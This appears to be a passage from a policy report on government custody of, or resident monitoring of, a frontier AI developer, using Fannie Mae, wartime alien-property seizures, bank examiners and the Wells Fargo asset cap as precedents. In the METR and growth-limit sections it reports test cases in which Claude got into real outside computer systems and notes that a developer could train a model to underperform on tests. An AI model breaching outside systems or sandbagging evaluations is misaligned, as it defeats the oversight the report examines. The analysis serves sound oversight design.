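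The companies bought slowly. Their holdings had grown by only $57.6 billion by the end of October, according to figures from the housing economist Tom Lawler published in *Lawler* (McBride, 2026). The gap between mortgage-bond yields and Treasury yields shrank sharply the day after Trump's announcement, then widened again. So the order probably did little for home buyers, but it shows how quickly a custodian can drop a long-standing limit that is its own policy.

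Pulte also made himself chairman of both companies. Slodysko reported that Pulte oversaw the firing of executives, and of ethics officials at Fannie Mae who were investigating him and his allies. In August 2026 the administration dismissed another dozen officials, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026). An official attributed some of those cuts to AI, and the dismissals alone don't show a political motive.

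### Why the government hasn't let go

The Trump administration had hoped to sell shares in the companies and end the conservatorships, but by November 2026 the plan had stalled, partly because the companies are short of capital. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance* puts their combined capital requirement at $328 billion and their net worth in early 2026 at $179 billion. Kaufman (2026), in *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put*, treats the whole $328 billion as missing, rather than the $149 billion difference, because Treasury's stake of about $192 billion doesn't count towards the requirement and the companies have almost no qualifying capital without it. The planned share sale would raise about $30 billion.

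New investors would also want to know what will happen to Treasury's claim. Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager who has long invested in both companies, wants Treasury to accept the roughly $300 billion it has already received as full repayment. That would make a release much easier, but it would be very generous to existing shareholders like him.

Politics also makes it hard to release the firms from conservatorship. Mortgage rates have passed 7 percent, and a release without government backing could push them higher. Leading Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, want any deal to include congressional oversight and protection for affordable housing. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to deal with ownership "the next year, the year after". An analyst quoted in *GSEs' futures to remain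 uncertain, possibly for years* (Finkelstein, 2026) thought the 2028 election was already reducing the chance of a release in 2027.

The companies' usefulness may also be an obstacle to their release. Some experts at a February conference thought the White House was losing interest in releasing them, and Inside Mortgage Finance linked this to the bond purchases.

Ackman also warned in an interview that a Democratic administration could use control over who gets mortgages against Republicans (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). Both parties have some reason to fear what the other would do with the companies, but only the party in power can give up control, and it can easily decide to wait.

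### What makes political use easy

In 2012, Treasury wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to forgive part of some borrowers' debts, but FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, refused because he doubted that it would save taxpayers money. A director today would find it harder to refuse, because *Collins* allows the president to fire the director at will. Biden replaced Trump's appointee on the day of the ruling.

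The conservatorships also have no deadline, so they continue by default, and nobody has to defend them in a vote every few years. Because the companies are profitable, leaving the conservatorships in place has been good for the government's finances. Georgetown's Steers Center describes how a temporary measure became a "politically convenient operating model".

Finally, the owners can do little to stop political use of the firms, because FHFA holds their votes and the anti-injunction clause keeps most complaints out of court until the money has been spent. Owners who controlled their company might have refused to buy $200 billion of bonds, or at least asked what the company would get in return.

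### The case for keeping control

The conservatorships were more than a power grab. Earlier in 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac handled more than 80 percent of new mortgages, and they kept operating through the worst housing crisis in decades. At the end of 2019, they were still responsible for $6.68 trillion of home loans. Taxpayers had put in $191.5 billion and deserved some control over how it was used.

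The Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse* adds that the companies exploited the advantages Congress had given them and could do so again if they were reprivatized. On this view, a company that depends on public backing should serve the public, and it was reasonable to ask the two companies to provide foreclosure relief.

That argument is fairly strong for help with mortgages. It is weaker for the payroll tax cut, which had nothing to do with housing, and for the bond order, which encouraged the companies to take a kind of risk that regulators had spent years reducing. Northmere has no public backing, so the argument doesn't apply to it yet. But under the holding mandate, Treasury would cover any shortfall, and after a few years somebody would surely point out that taxpayers were paying for a model they weren't allowed to use.

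### Why this rarely happens at the FDIC

The FDIC has closed thousands of banks but turned few of them into instruments of policy, mostly because it doesn't hold them long enough. Once a healthy bank has bought the deposits and branches, politicians can direct only the remaining loans and lawsuits, which dwindle as they are settled.

The FDIC's insurance fund is financed by premiums from banks, and whatever the FDIC recovers from a failed bank goes to creditors and back into the fund, so a president can't pay for a tax cut by holding on to the bank. The least-cost rule also gives officials a legal reason to refuse political requests. If a senator asks the FDIC to keep a failed bank open because it lends to farmers, the FDIC can answer that it has to take the cheapest option.

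The exceptions tend to involve banks that the FDIC kept. It ran the mortgage lender IndyMac as conservator for about eight months in 2008 and 2009. Its chairman, Sheila Bair, used the bank to test a way of lowering borrowers' payments, which became a model for the national programme. The FDIC argued that this also made the loans more valuable, and it may have been right. Still, the case suggests that the FDIC's restraint depends heavily on selling banks quickly, not just on its culture.

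### What Northmere's custodian would have in common with FHFA

| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A failed bank | Northmere under a holding mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long custody lasts | 18 years so far | Usually a weekend for the main business | Until Congress ends it |
| What the government gains by waiting | Profits and influence over mortgages | Very little | Revenue and a powerful model |
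| Legal test for decisions | Broad discretion | Least cost | A ban on development, sale and sharing |
| Who wants to use it | Politicians worried about housing | Other banks, which can buy it | The military, intelligence agencies and competitors |
| What the owners would resist | Losing their profits | Little, as they have usually lost everything | The freeze, but not a restart |

Northmere looks much more like Fannie Mae than like a failed bank. Its one clear advantage over Fannie Mae is the ban, since FHFA was under no similar instruction.

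Demand for the model would put that ban under heavy pressure. In 2026 the Pentagon pushed hard for fewer restrictions on Claude, a model it was already using. Northmere's unfinished model might be better than anything the Pentagon could buy. A general could make a good case for using it, since it already exists, foreign governments may soon have something similar, and using it to find weaknesses in American power stations wouldn't involve any new training. The mandate would still forbid this, but few officials would want to explain after an attack why they hadn't used the model.

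Secrecy makes the problem worse. Lawler can see the bond purchases because the companies publish their holdings every month, but if an intelligence agency copied Northmere's weights to its own classified computers, Northmere's electricity meters would show nothing unusual.

The same person could even end up on both sides of the request. Wolak (2026) reported in *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table* that Trump chose Pulte in June 2026 to serve also as acting director of national intelligence, starting at the end of the month. Analysts told Martinez (2026), in *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*, that this would further delay the firms' release from conservatorship. Such a dual role would have been far more serious at Northmere, because the official forbidden to lend out the weights would also have overseen the agencies that wanted them.

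A custodian with the managers' powers could also change how the public model answers questions about the president, or cut off a newspaper that uses it for research. Northmere would have records of what millions of people had asked it. When police demand such records, a company can fight the demand in court, but here the government's own appointee would decide whether to object.

### Which safeguards would help

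A deadline would force the public debate that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have mostly avoided, but it would be safer to apply it to the custodian than to custody itself. If custody expired, a deadlock in Congress could return a dangerous model to people who wanted to finish it. The ban on development would therefore be permanent, while the custodian would have to leave after, say, three years. Congress would then have to confirm a successor, and the weights would stay sealed in the meantime. Congress might approve each successor without much thought, as it did when it extended the mortgage fee, but someone would at least have to answer questions.

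Northmere's $2.4 billion annual surplus would be better paid into a trust for its creditors and owners than to Treasury. Paying Treasury would protect the custodian from temptation, but the profit sweep at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows that Treasury can be tempted instead. With a trust, nobody in government could spend the money, so the government would have less reason to prolong the custody. The payments could also reduce any compensation it owed. A later Congress could still try to take the money, though the owners would then have a strong claim to get it back. A levy on all large AI developers could cover the cost of guarding the weights, much as banks pay for the FDIC.

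**A ban on use** only works if it is in a statute. FHFA could raise its $40 billion limit by email because it had set that limit itself, and the separate Treasury cap comes from an agreement that two agencies can amend. The ban should name the military and intelligence agencies and cover running the sealed model as well as training it. It should also bar the custodian from holding any other government job.

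The ban is harder to enforce after *Collins*, because the president may be able to fire an enforcement official in the executive branch. Congress could also let Northmere's competitors sue to enforce it. They can afford good lawyers and would not want the government to use a rival's best model or give it to a favoured contractor. But they would be acting out of self-interest, so they would be no help if the government secretly shared the model with all of them.

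Splitting the key to the sealed weights among several holders could stop a president who ignored the law, but only if the holders the president can pressure have too few shares to open the vault. In the earlier example, any three of five holders could open it, and only two, a court and Congress's auditor, are clearly outside the executive branch. The president might therefore get the three shares needed from the custodian, the technical agency and the national laboratory.

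Requiring four shares would fix this, but with the same 2 percent risk for each share, the chance of losing the key would rise to about 0.4 percent a year. Giving the laboratory's share to a second court would fix it without increasing that risk. Neither arrangement protects the public model.

**Reports to Congress.** Annual reports written by the custodian will mostly contain what the custodian wants to say. FHFA already reports to Congress every year and publishes a scorecard of its goals for the companies, according to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*. Neither the reports nor the scorecard prevented the bond order, and the public learned about the January email because the Associated Press obtained a copy.

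The companies' monthly figures have been much more useful. After a news story reported that their bond holdings had fallen between April and August, Pulte announced in September that they were starting to buy "large quantities" of bonds. Lawler was able to use the figures to check that claim within weeks, and found that Fannie Mae's holdings rose by just $142 million in October. Northmere's custodian should have to publish similar numbers every month, including electricity use at each site, revenue from government customers, requests for user records, and each time the keyholders opened the vault. The people who compile them shouldn't work for the custodian, who could otherwise fire them as Fannie Mae fired its ethics officials.

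## Holding a firm for years and disposing of it: the Alien Property Custodian

Nobody knows how the custody of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will end, but some wartime custodies offer completed examples. The Alien Property Custodian's office kept a large chemical company for 23 years before selling it, and disposed of thousands of German patents within months of seizing them. The record is discouraging for anyone hoping to freeze technology, because the office usually tried to put what it seized to use.

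### From safekeeping to sale in six months

Under the original Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917, the Custodian was "a mere conservator" who could sell property only to prevent waste, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926). In March 1918 Congress let him sell it as if he owned it, because the limit on sales had sometimes helped the enemy. That November, a week before the Armistice, Congress also let him seize enemy-owned patents.

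In 1918 Congress abandoned safekeeping after less than six months, which is a bad sign for a holding mandate that only Congress can end.

### How the office took over a company

Roosevelt revived the office in March 1942. If its investigators found that enemies controlled a company, the Custodian signed a vesting order, which made him the owner of their shares. He could also direct the business immediately, without waiting to elect a new board. If the owners were friendly but lived under German occupation, he could issue a supervisory order instead. That gave him control without ownership, and he could end it by revoking the order.

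The Office of Alien Property Custodian's *Annual report for the period March 11, 1942 to June 30, 1943* counts 318 businesses in which it took over enemy interests. The office assigned 212 of them for liquidation and kept 89 running for the time being. It left managers in place if it trusted them, partly because good replacements didn't want to give up secure jobs. The office had 1,055 employees, borrowed others from the FDIC, and could charge its costs to the property it held.

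Enemy owners had no promise of compensation, since the office left that question to Congress. People who said they weren't enemies could apply to a three-member committee, but the Custodian made the final decision. If they sued instead, they had to prove that they owned the property and weren't acting for an enemy.

The office saw little point in locking up factories or patents, because an idle factory made nothing for the war. The Treasury, which controlled enemy cash, only had to stop people from spending it. A custodian freezing Northmere would have to treat the model weights as the Treasury treated cash, by stopping people from using them.

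### The Chemical Foundation

Before the First World War, German companies dominated the American market for synthetic dyes and many medicines. A. Mitchell Palmer, the first Custodian, wanted to keep their patents out of German hands and help American manufacturers use them. Under his plan, a new company, the Chemical Foundation, bought the patents in 1919. Investors from the chemical industry supplied its capital, but five trustees held all the votes, and dividends couldn't exceed 6 percent. The Foundation had to license the patents to American firms on equal terms.

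The Foundation paid $271,850, or less than $60 for each of the 4,764 patents it owned by 1921, and went on to collect nearly $700,000 in royalties. There was no public auction. Francis Garvan, who succeeded Palmer as Custodian and signed the transfers, was also the Foundation's president.

The government later sued to undo the sale, alleging that manufacturers had deceived officials to protect a monopoly. The lower courts found no fraud, and in 1926 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sale. The justices assumed the price was far too low, but decided this gave the German owners no claim, because Congress can confiscate enemy property without paying. They also refused to review the official reasons for selling privately. Garvan's two jobs didn't invalidate the sale either, since he had no financial interest in the Foundation.

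Northmere's American owners would have a much better claim to compensation. But if Congress let a president sell the weights privately whenever that seemed "in the public interest", judges might be equally unwilling to question the president's reasons.

### What happened to American invention

Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied 727 of the seized patents, which the Foundation licensed to American firms. They compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry where firms had licensed at least one patent with thousands of related fields where they had licensed none. After the war, American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field, an increase of 20 to 25 percent.

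Firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked for this in several ways and concluded that their estimate was, if anything, too low. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no similar increase.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because a patent often leaves out what a manufacturer needs to know. During a court case in 1923, a chemist trained at Yale and Columbia couldn't make a gout drug from a seized German patent. Licences held by the chemical company Du Pont had about four times as much effect on its inventions as licences held by other firms, which suggests that people learned by making the products.

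Model weights would spread a capability much faster. A company that obtained Northmere's finished model could run it as soon as it had enough chips, even if it did not know how to train one.

### Free licences in the Second World War

In the 1940s the office kept the patents but stopped charging for most of them. By mid-1943 it had taken about 4,800 patent applications and 36,700 patents, roughly 5 percent of all unexpired US patents. American firms could use patents taken from enemies without paying royalties, unless another American already had exclusive rights. For patents from occupied countries that nobody had yet licensed, the office planned to charge royalties only after the war.

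The Office of Alien Property Custodian worked hard to find users for its patents. It sold a catalogue of them for $5 and published applications that the Patent Office would normally have kept secret. Its staff also went through abandoned applications and found a missing step in making nitroglycerin from petroleum. They gave war agencies information on subjects including atomic energy. Even so, the office had issued only 107 licences by June 1943, covering less than 1 percent of what it held.

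After Japan conquered the Dutch East Indies, the Allies lost most of their quinine and needed a synthetic malaria drug. Winthrop Chemical, half-owned by a company the Custodian had seized, gave the other drug companies in the programme free licences and shared its manufacturing experience with them.

### General Aniline and Film

That company was General Aniline and Film. Time's *Who Owns Aniline?* describes it as the second-largest maker of photographic equipment in the United States and a leading producer of dyes. Most of its shares were held by a Swiss company later known as Interhandel, which the US government considered a front for the German chemical cartel I.G. Farben. Time's *Clean Slate at Aniline* reported that in early 1942 the Treasury replaced the remaining directors with four people of its own choosing. The new Custodian then took about 2.5 million shares, according to the National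 Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)*.

Interhandel insisted it was independent of Farben and sued in 1948 for the return of its shares. Switzerland took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which declined to rule in 1959 because Interhandel could still pursue its case in American courts. Interhandel and the US government eventually agreed to sell the company and share the proceeds.

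In March 1965 the government sold its shares in General Aniline for more than $329 million. Time had described it as a $62 million company before the seizure. Consumer prices had roughly doubled in the meantime, and the company had absorbed another business, but government control hadn't ruined it. It had kept making and selling its products, which a frozen AI developer could do only until its model became obsolete.

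The other business was General Dyestuff, which sold General Aniline's dyes. The Custodian had seized its shares in 1942 too, although the shareholders were American. Some of them had bought shares at $100 in 1939, when the book value was about $475, so it was reasonable to suspect that they were holding them for Farben. The shareholders settled their claims in 1945 and 1951, but Congress later let them sue again, and they claimed $22.2 million of the sale proceeds. In 1971, 13 years after the majority shareholder died, the U.S. Court of Claims decided in *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* that the shares had belonged to them.

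### A custodian told to withhold

In both wars, seizure helped the technology spread because the Custodian wanted more production. A custodian with the opposite goal would have to reverse most of the office's habits:

- It would keep research records secret, including from the military, instead of publishing them.
- It would refuse licences. The office could revoke a patent licence for misconduct, but nobody can reliably take back a copy of a model.
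- It would look for buyers who wanted to leave the technology unused. The office planned to reject anyone who wanted a company only to suppress it.

An AI custodian would also have trouble showing that it was doing a good job. The wartime office could point to medicines and machine parts, but a successful freeze yields no products to show. A custodian who withholds a patent only has to wait for it to expire. Model weights have no expiry date, although a model may stop being dangerous once everyone else has something better.

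### Four ways to end the custody

A custodian could eventually return Northmere to its owners, sell it, transfer it to a public body or destroy its models.

| Exit | What it requires | How it could undo the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the owners | Proof that they have fixed the problem, or lasting limits on training | The limits expire, or the owners find a way round them |
| Sale | A buyer who will run the public model and develop nothing | The buyer resells the firm, goes bankrupt or breaks the promise |
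| Transfer to a public body | A new law, steady funding and a charter that bans development | Officials change the charter or use the model themselves |
| Destruction of the models | An end to the lawsuits, and a thorough search for copies | A hidden copy survives, or somebody trains a replacement |

**Return** makes most sense if the owners could fix the original problem. If the government took over Northmere because thieves could easily copy its weights, and outside testers later found its new security good enough, the government would have little reason to keep the firm. If the model itself was the danger, the owners would have to accept limits on what they did next.

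Limits on who can own a seized company after its sale have a poor record. After the First World War, the Custodian sold German companies on condition that they didn't go back to German owners. In some cases, trustees had to approve any sale of shares for two to five years, but they could end the arrangement early if they all agreed, and many did. Within a few years, German firms again had close ties to many of the companies. Some regained control through contracts, without owning any shares.

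Northmere could do something similar by promising not to train models and then lending its researchers to a competitor in return for access to the competitor's next model. The limits would therefore have to cover partnerships and licences as well as training, and they should be in a statute that the company and its trustees can't waive.

**Sale** has the same weakness, and the price makes it worse. In the earlier example, the cloud company that promised never to train a model offered $16 billion less than a rival developer. Selling to the cloud company would suit a freeze, but the owners would probably demand the $16 billion from the government. The cloud company would also receive the public model's weights, which another developer could use as a starting point. The custodian could reduce that risk by keeping the weights and selling only the right to serve the model from computers under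 the custodian's control.

**Transfer to a public body** could follow the Chemical Foundation's structure, in which the people who put up the money had no votes. The new body's charter would have to forbid licensing, which was the Foundation's purpose. The Foundation's trustees were due to keep control for 17 years, long enough for every patent to expire, but a body holding model weights would need rules with no end date.

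The custodian could also split up the firm. In 1943 the wartime office arranged for Guatemala's government to take over a plantation company's land, while a US agency paid $1.7 million for the exclusive right to develop the trees whose bark contains quinine. Northmere's public model could similarly go to a public utility, and its unfinished model to an archive with guards and no AI chips. The archive would be a poor place to restart development, though a later government could move the weights elsewhere.

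**Destruction** is the only exit that removes the need to guard the weights, but it is the hardest to combine with a long lawsuit. The government could sell General Aniline and argue about the money afterwards, but once a model is deleted, nobody can test whether it was dangerous. Before deleting a model, the custodian should let experts for both sides test it under guard and give the results to the court.

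## Placing monitors inside the firm instead of taking it over

If the government left Northmere's managers in charge and put someone inside to watch them, it would have no firm to run and nothing to dispose of later. It would also have less control. How much less depends on the kind of outsider:

| Outsider | What they may see | Whom they report to | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited reviewer | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, and usually the public | Nothing |
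| Corporate monitor | Staff and documents relevant to a settlement or court order | The prosecutor or judge, and the company | Nothing directly |
| Resident bank examiner | Nearly all the bank's records | A bank regulator | Nothing alone, but the regulator can issue orders |
| Resident nuclear inspector | The whole plant, without warning | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nothing alone, but the commission can close the plant |
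| Regulator enforcing a growth limit | The figure it limits, plus whatever its examiners see | Itself | Growth above the limit |

### What METR could establish at Anthropic

A company can invite reviewers without any new law. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

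METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but didn't think Anthropic's report had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on later tests it ran on the model.

The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They had much less faith in the safeguards, and doubted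 that the methods behind the conclusion would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

An outsider who reads a good report can find flaws in its argument, but can't say much about dangers the company itself has missed. An official deciding whether to seize Northmere would need to know about those dangers too.

Reviewers learn more when they work inside the company. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six people and that the company couldn't veto their conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw between August and late October, including test scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but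 not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although the risk was still low. That assessment came out on November 5, almost four months later, and Northmere could have finished its training run by then.

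Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential details. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR.

Preparing for an inspection can uncover problems that a firm has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude got into real outside computer systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting files for METR in August found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

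One objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before the new access began, but the point about authority still holds.

The methods are also immature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" when nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized OpenAI's proposal for federal rules for relying on audits that nobody yet knows how to do. Counting chips or copies of the weights is much easier, so a monitor enforcing a freeze would have a simpler job than one judging whether a model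 is safe.

### Volkswagen and Apple

A corporate monitor has somewhat more authority, because a company that obstructs one may be breaking a settlement or defying a judge.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to US criminal charges over software it used to cheat on emissions tests for its diesel cars. As part of the deal, Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, monitored the company for three years while it continued to make cars. In 2018 Thompson complained that Volkswagen was withholding documents, citing legal confidentiality and German privacy law, but in September 2020 he certified that its new compliance programme was good enough.

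A custodian at Northmere would have less trouble with legal privilege, since it could take over the company's right to waive it. A monitor would have to negotiate for privileged documents, and the company's lawyers would fight hardest to withhold those about a failed safety test.

Apple resisted its court-appointed monitor from the start. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to check its antitrust compliance. Bromwich's first bill was $138,432 for two weeks' work. Apple objected to the fees and to his requests to interview senior executives, and asked Cote to remove him, but she refused. An appeals court halted the monitoring for about three weeks, then let it continue within narrower limits.

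The Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship after two years. It thought Apple's compliance programme had improved, but complained that the company had never really cooperated with Bromwich. That may be acceptable when the subject is staff training on antitrust law, but if Northmere shut out a monitor for three weeks, it could complete about a sixth of its training run in that time.

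### Examiners who work on the premises

The largest US banks have government examiners in their offices all year. Examiners can look at nearly everything and question employees under oath, but they can't cancel a loan or a trade themselves. They report problems to their agency, which can order the bank to stop. In urgent cases the order takes effect immediately, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it.

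Supervisors can find problems at a firm and still fail to stop them, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the Federal Reserve gave it a larger, dedicated supervisory team. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had lowered its overall rating the previous summer and started preparing an enforcement action, but seven months later they still hadn't issued it.

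Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve, published that April, concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and hadn't made it fix the ones they found. They often wanted more evidence before acting. The rule that forces regulators to close a bank with too little capital didn't help, because the bank's reported capital looked healthy almost to the end.

Nuclear inspectors have had similar failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. They can go where employees go, and plant staff aren't allowed to warn each other that an inspector is coming. The commission can also close a plant, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

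In late 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the reactor, but agreed to let it run until February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's six-inch steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay.

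Officials at Northmere would feel the same pressure, since each idle day of research computing costs over $20 million. An examiner's finding should therefore set a deadline for the agency to respond. For example, if an examiner reports an unlisted training run, the agency could have 24 hours to order a halt or publish its reasons for not doing so. Supervisors could still make the wrong decision, but they couldn't delay it for seven months.

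### Wells Fargo's seven years under a cap

The closest example of a regulator freezing a company but leaving its managers in charge began on February 2, 2018, when the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised, and the bank had charged hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they didn't need. The Federal Reserve was not convinced that the bank was under control, even after it had been fined.

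The order capped the bank's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. It could still take deposits and make loans, but to add business in one place it had to shrink somewhere else. To get the cap lifted, it had to:

1. write plans for better oversight by its board and better control of risk
2. get the Federal Reserve to accept the plans, and carry them out
3. have outsiders review the results
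4. satisfy the Federal Reserve that the changes had worked.

Wells Fargo consented to the order, so there was no court fight. It also agreed to replace four directors that year. The Federal Reserve measured the assets as a daily average over two quarters, so one customer's large deposit wouldn't put the bank in breach.

Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, and hoped to have it lifted fairly soon. That took seven years and a change of chief executive, from Tim Sloan to Charlie Scharf in 2019. The bank turned away some corporate deposits and cut back parts of its trading business. Meanwhile, its competitor JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion of assets to $4 trillion.

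The Federal Reserve loosened the cap once, in April 2020, to exempt emergency pandemic loans to small businesses, but it made the bank give up its profits from them. It lifted the cap altogether on June 3, 2025.

The Federal Reserve's 2018 cap on Wells Fargo's assets was very effective at limiting the bank's growth. The managers did the work, the government paid nothing, and the bank had a strong reason to fix its problems. The cap was less effective against misconduct. In December 2022 another regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, and some of the mistreatment had continued after 2018.

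The cap also relied on a number that Wells Fargo already calculated every day and that outsiders could compare with its accounts, so the bank would have had difficulty hiding $100 billion of loans.

### A growth limit for AI

Under the SAFE AI Act, a growth limit could apply to a model's capabilities or to what goes into developing it. Both are harder to measure than a bank's assets.

METR's work at Anthropic illustrates how hard it would be to enforce a legal limit on the acceleration of AI capabilities. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. If the law had set a limit of 1.5, Anthropic could have broken it or complied with it depending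 on which assumption was used. A developer that wanted to stay under a limit could also train its model to do badly on the tests.

Limiting computing is more practical, but holding it at today's level, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo's assets, wouldn't stop progress. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with the same researchers and research computing keeps improving its software at the same pace. To halve that pace, a regulator would have to cut research computing by almost 80 percent, because 0.21^0.45 is about 0.5. The cut would have to be deeper if AI agents did more of the researchers' work.

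An AI limit should also apply every day rather than as an average. If Northmere were allowed to spend an average of $0.7 billion a month over six months, it could spend $0.2 billion a month for three months and then $1.2 billion a month for the next three, which might be enough for an unusually large training run.

The limit could be zero, which would freeze research without appointing a custodian. But Wells Fargo's managers still had a business to run under the cap and could hope to have the cap lifted. Managers under a permanent ban on research would have less reason to cooperate, and they would still control the weights.

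### Who would employ the examiners?

The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". With these powers, officials could act on what the evaluators reported. But because the emergency power would take effect long before most of the Act's other measures, officials might at first have to use it without evaluators to advise them.

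The Trump administration's July plan would rely more on the industry. Claims Journal reported that the proposed regulator would answer to the SEC, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra) does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a similar body. Its independent technical experts would review models, and fees from AI companies would pay for its staff and computing.

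Industry money would help to hire good engineers, which is the hardest part of the job. Finra can also fine brokers and bar them from the business. But it received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit years before the SEC sued, and didn't stop the sales. There are only a few leading AI developers, so each would pay a large share of the regulator's budget, and the regulator might hesitate to close down a company that supplied a tenth of its income.

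Private evaluators have a similar weakness if companies choose them. Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, has the most detailed plan for avoiding this. Government examiners, including a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the biggest banks, would do all the monitoring at first. Private evaluators could join later, but their fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, the amount each could earn from any one developer would be capped, and examiners would have to rotate. Developers would report how much of their research is done by AI every quarter, and within four business days of any major change.

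Under ARI's plan, senior officials could also order an immediate halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and would also lapse if the court took too long to rule. By contrast, under Title II, the law for failing financial companies, a takeover goes ahead if the judge doesn't rule in time. ARI's version is fairer to the company, but a dangerous training run could resume because a judge was slow. Anthropic's draft would give the government even less power, because it would have to persuade a court before blocking a model.

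ARI's plan might miss developers that train efficiently, because it covers only those that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have started a training run of at least 10^26 operations. ARI accepts that developers may eventually match the best models with less computing, and Kaplan's account of the Claude models suggests that this has already begun. ARI expects the regulator to adjust the threshold and wants to replace it eventually with a test of what models can do.

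### When watching is enough

| | Resident examiners | Custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Already inside when trouble starts, but can lose months waiting for a decision | Can stop work within hours, after difficult preparations |
| Expertise | Enough to question the engineers | Enough to direct them, and to replace some |
| Legal exposure | Disputes over searches and confidential documents | Possible compensation for the whole business |
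| Risk of capture | By the company, after years of working together | By politicians who want the model |
| Ability to stop work | Through managers who obey, or an official order | Direct |

Twenty examiners at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million a year, less than Northmere spends on half a day of research computing. Examiners also leave the managers to keep the public model running, which a custodian would find difficult.

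Monitors would still need a law authorizing them. Officials can inspect some heavily regulated businesses without a warrant, but in 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four such industries, including mining and gun dealing, so Northmere could demand a chance to challenge a search in court. It might also argue that a permanent government office in its building is a taking of property. The Court has treated some access rules as takings, but it said in 2021 that the government can generally require inspections as a condition of a licence. A licensing law would therefore solve much of the problem.

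Whether monitors are a better choice than a takeover depends mostly on whether the managers would obey them. Examiners and a halt order could stop a training run with far less disruption than taking custody of the firm, but if the managers refused to comply, an examiner might see someone copy the weights and be unable to stop it.

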